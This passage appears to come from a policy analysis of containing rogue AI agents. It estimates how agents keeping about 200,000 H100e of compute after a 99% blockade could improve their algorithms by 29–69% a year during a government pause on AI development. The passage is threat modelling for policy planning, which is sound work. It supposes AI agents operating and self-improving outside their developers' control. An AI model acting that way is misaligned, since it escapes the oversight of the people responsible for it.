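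If governments paused AI development by stopping frontier training and the release of stronger open models, rogue agents would lose their main source of improvement, but developers would also stop advancing. On the same assumptions, agents with all 200,000 H100e left by a 99% blockade would improve their algorithms by 29% to 69% a year. That is slower than the industry's recent pace, but it would narrow the gap with the paused developers. A government planning a long pause would therefore need higher coverage than one that expected its own laboratories to keep advancing.
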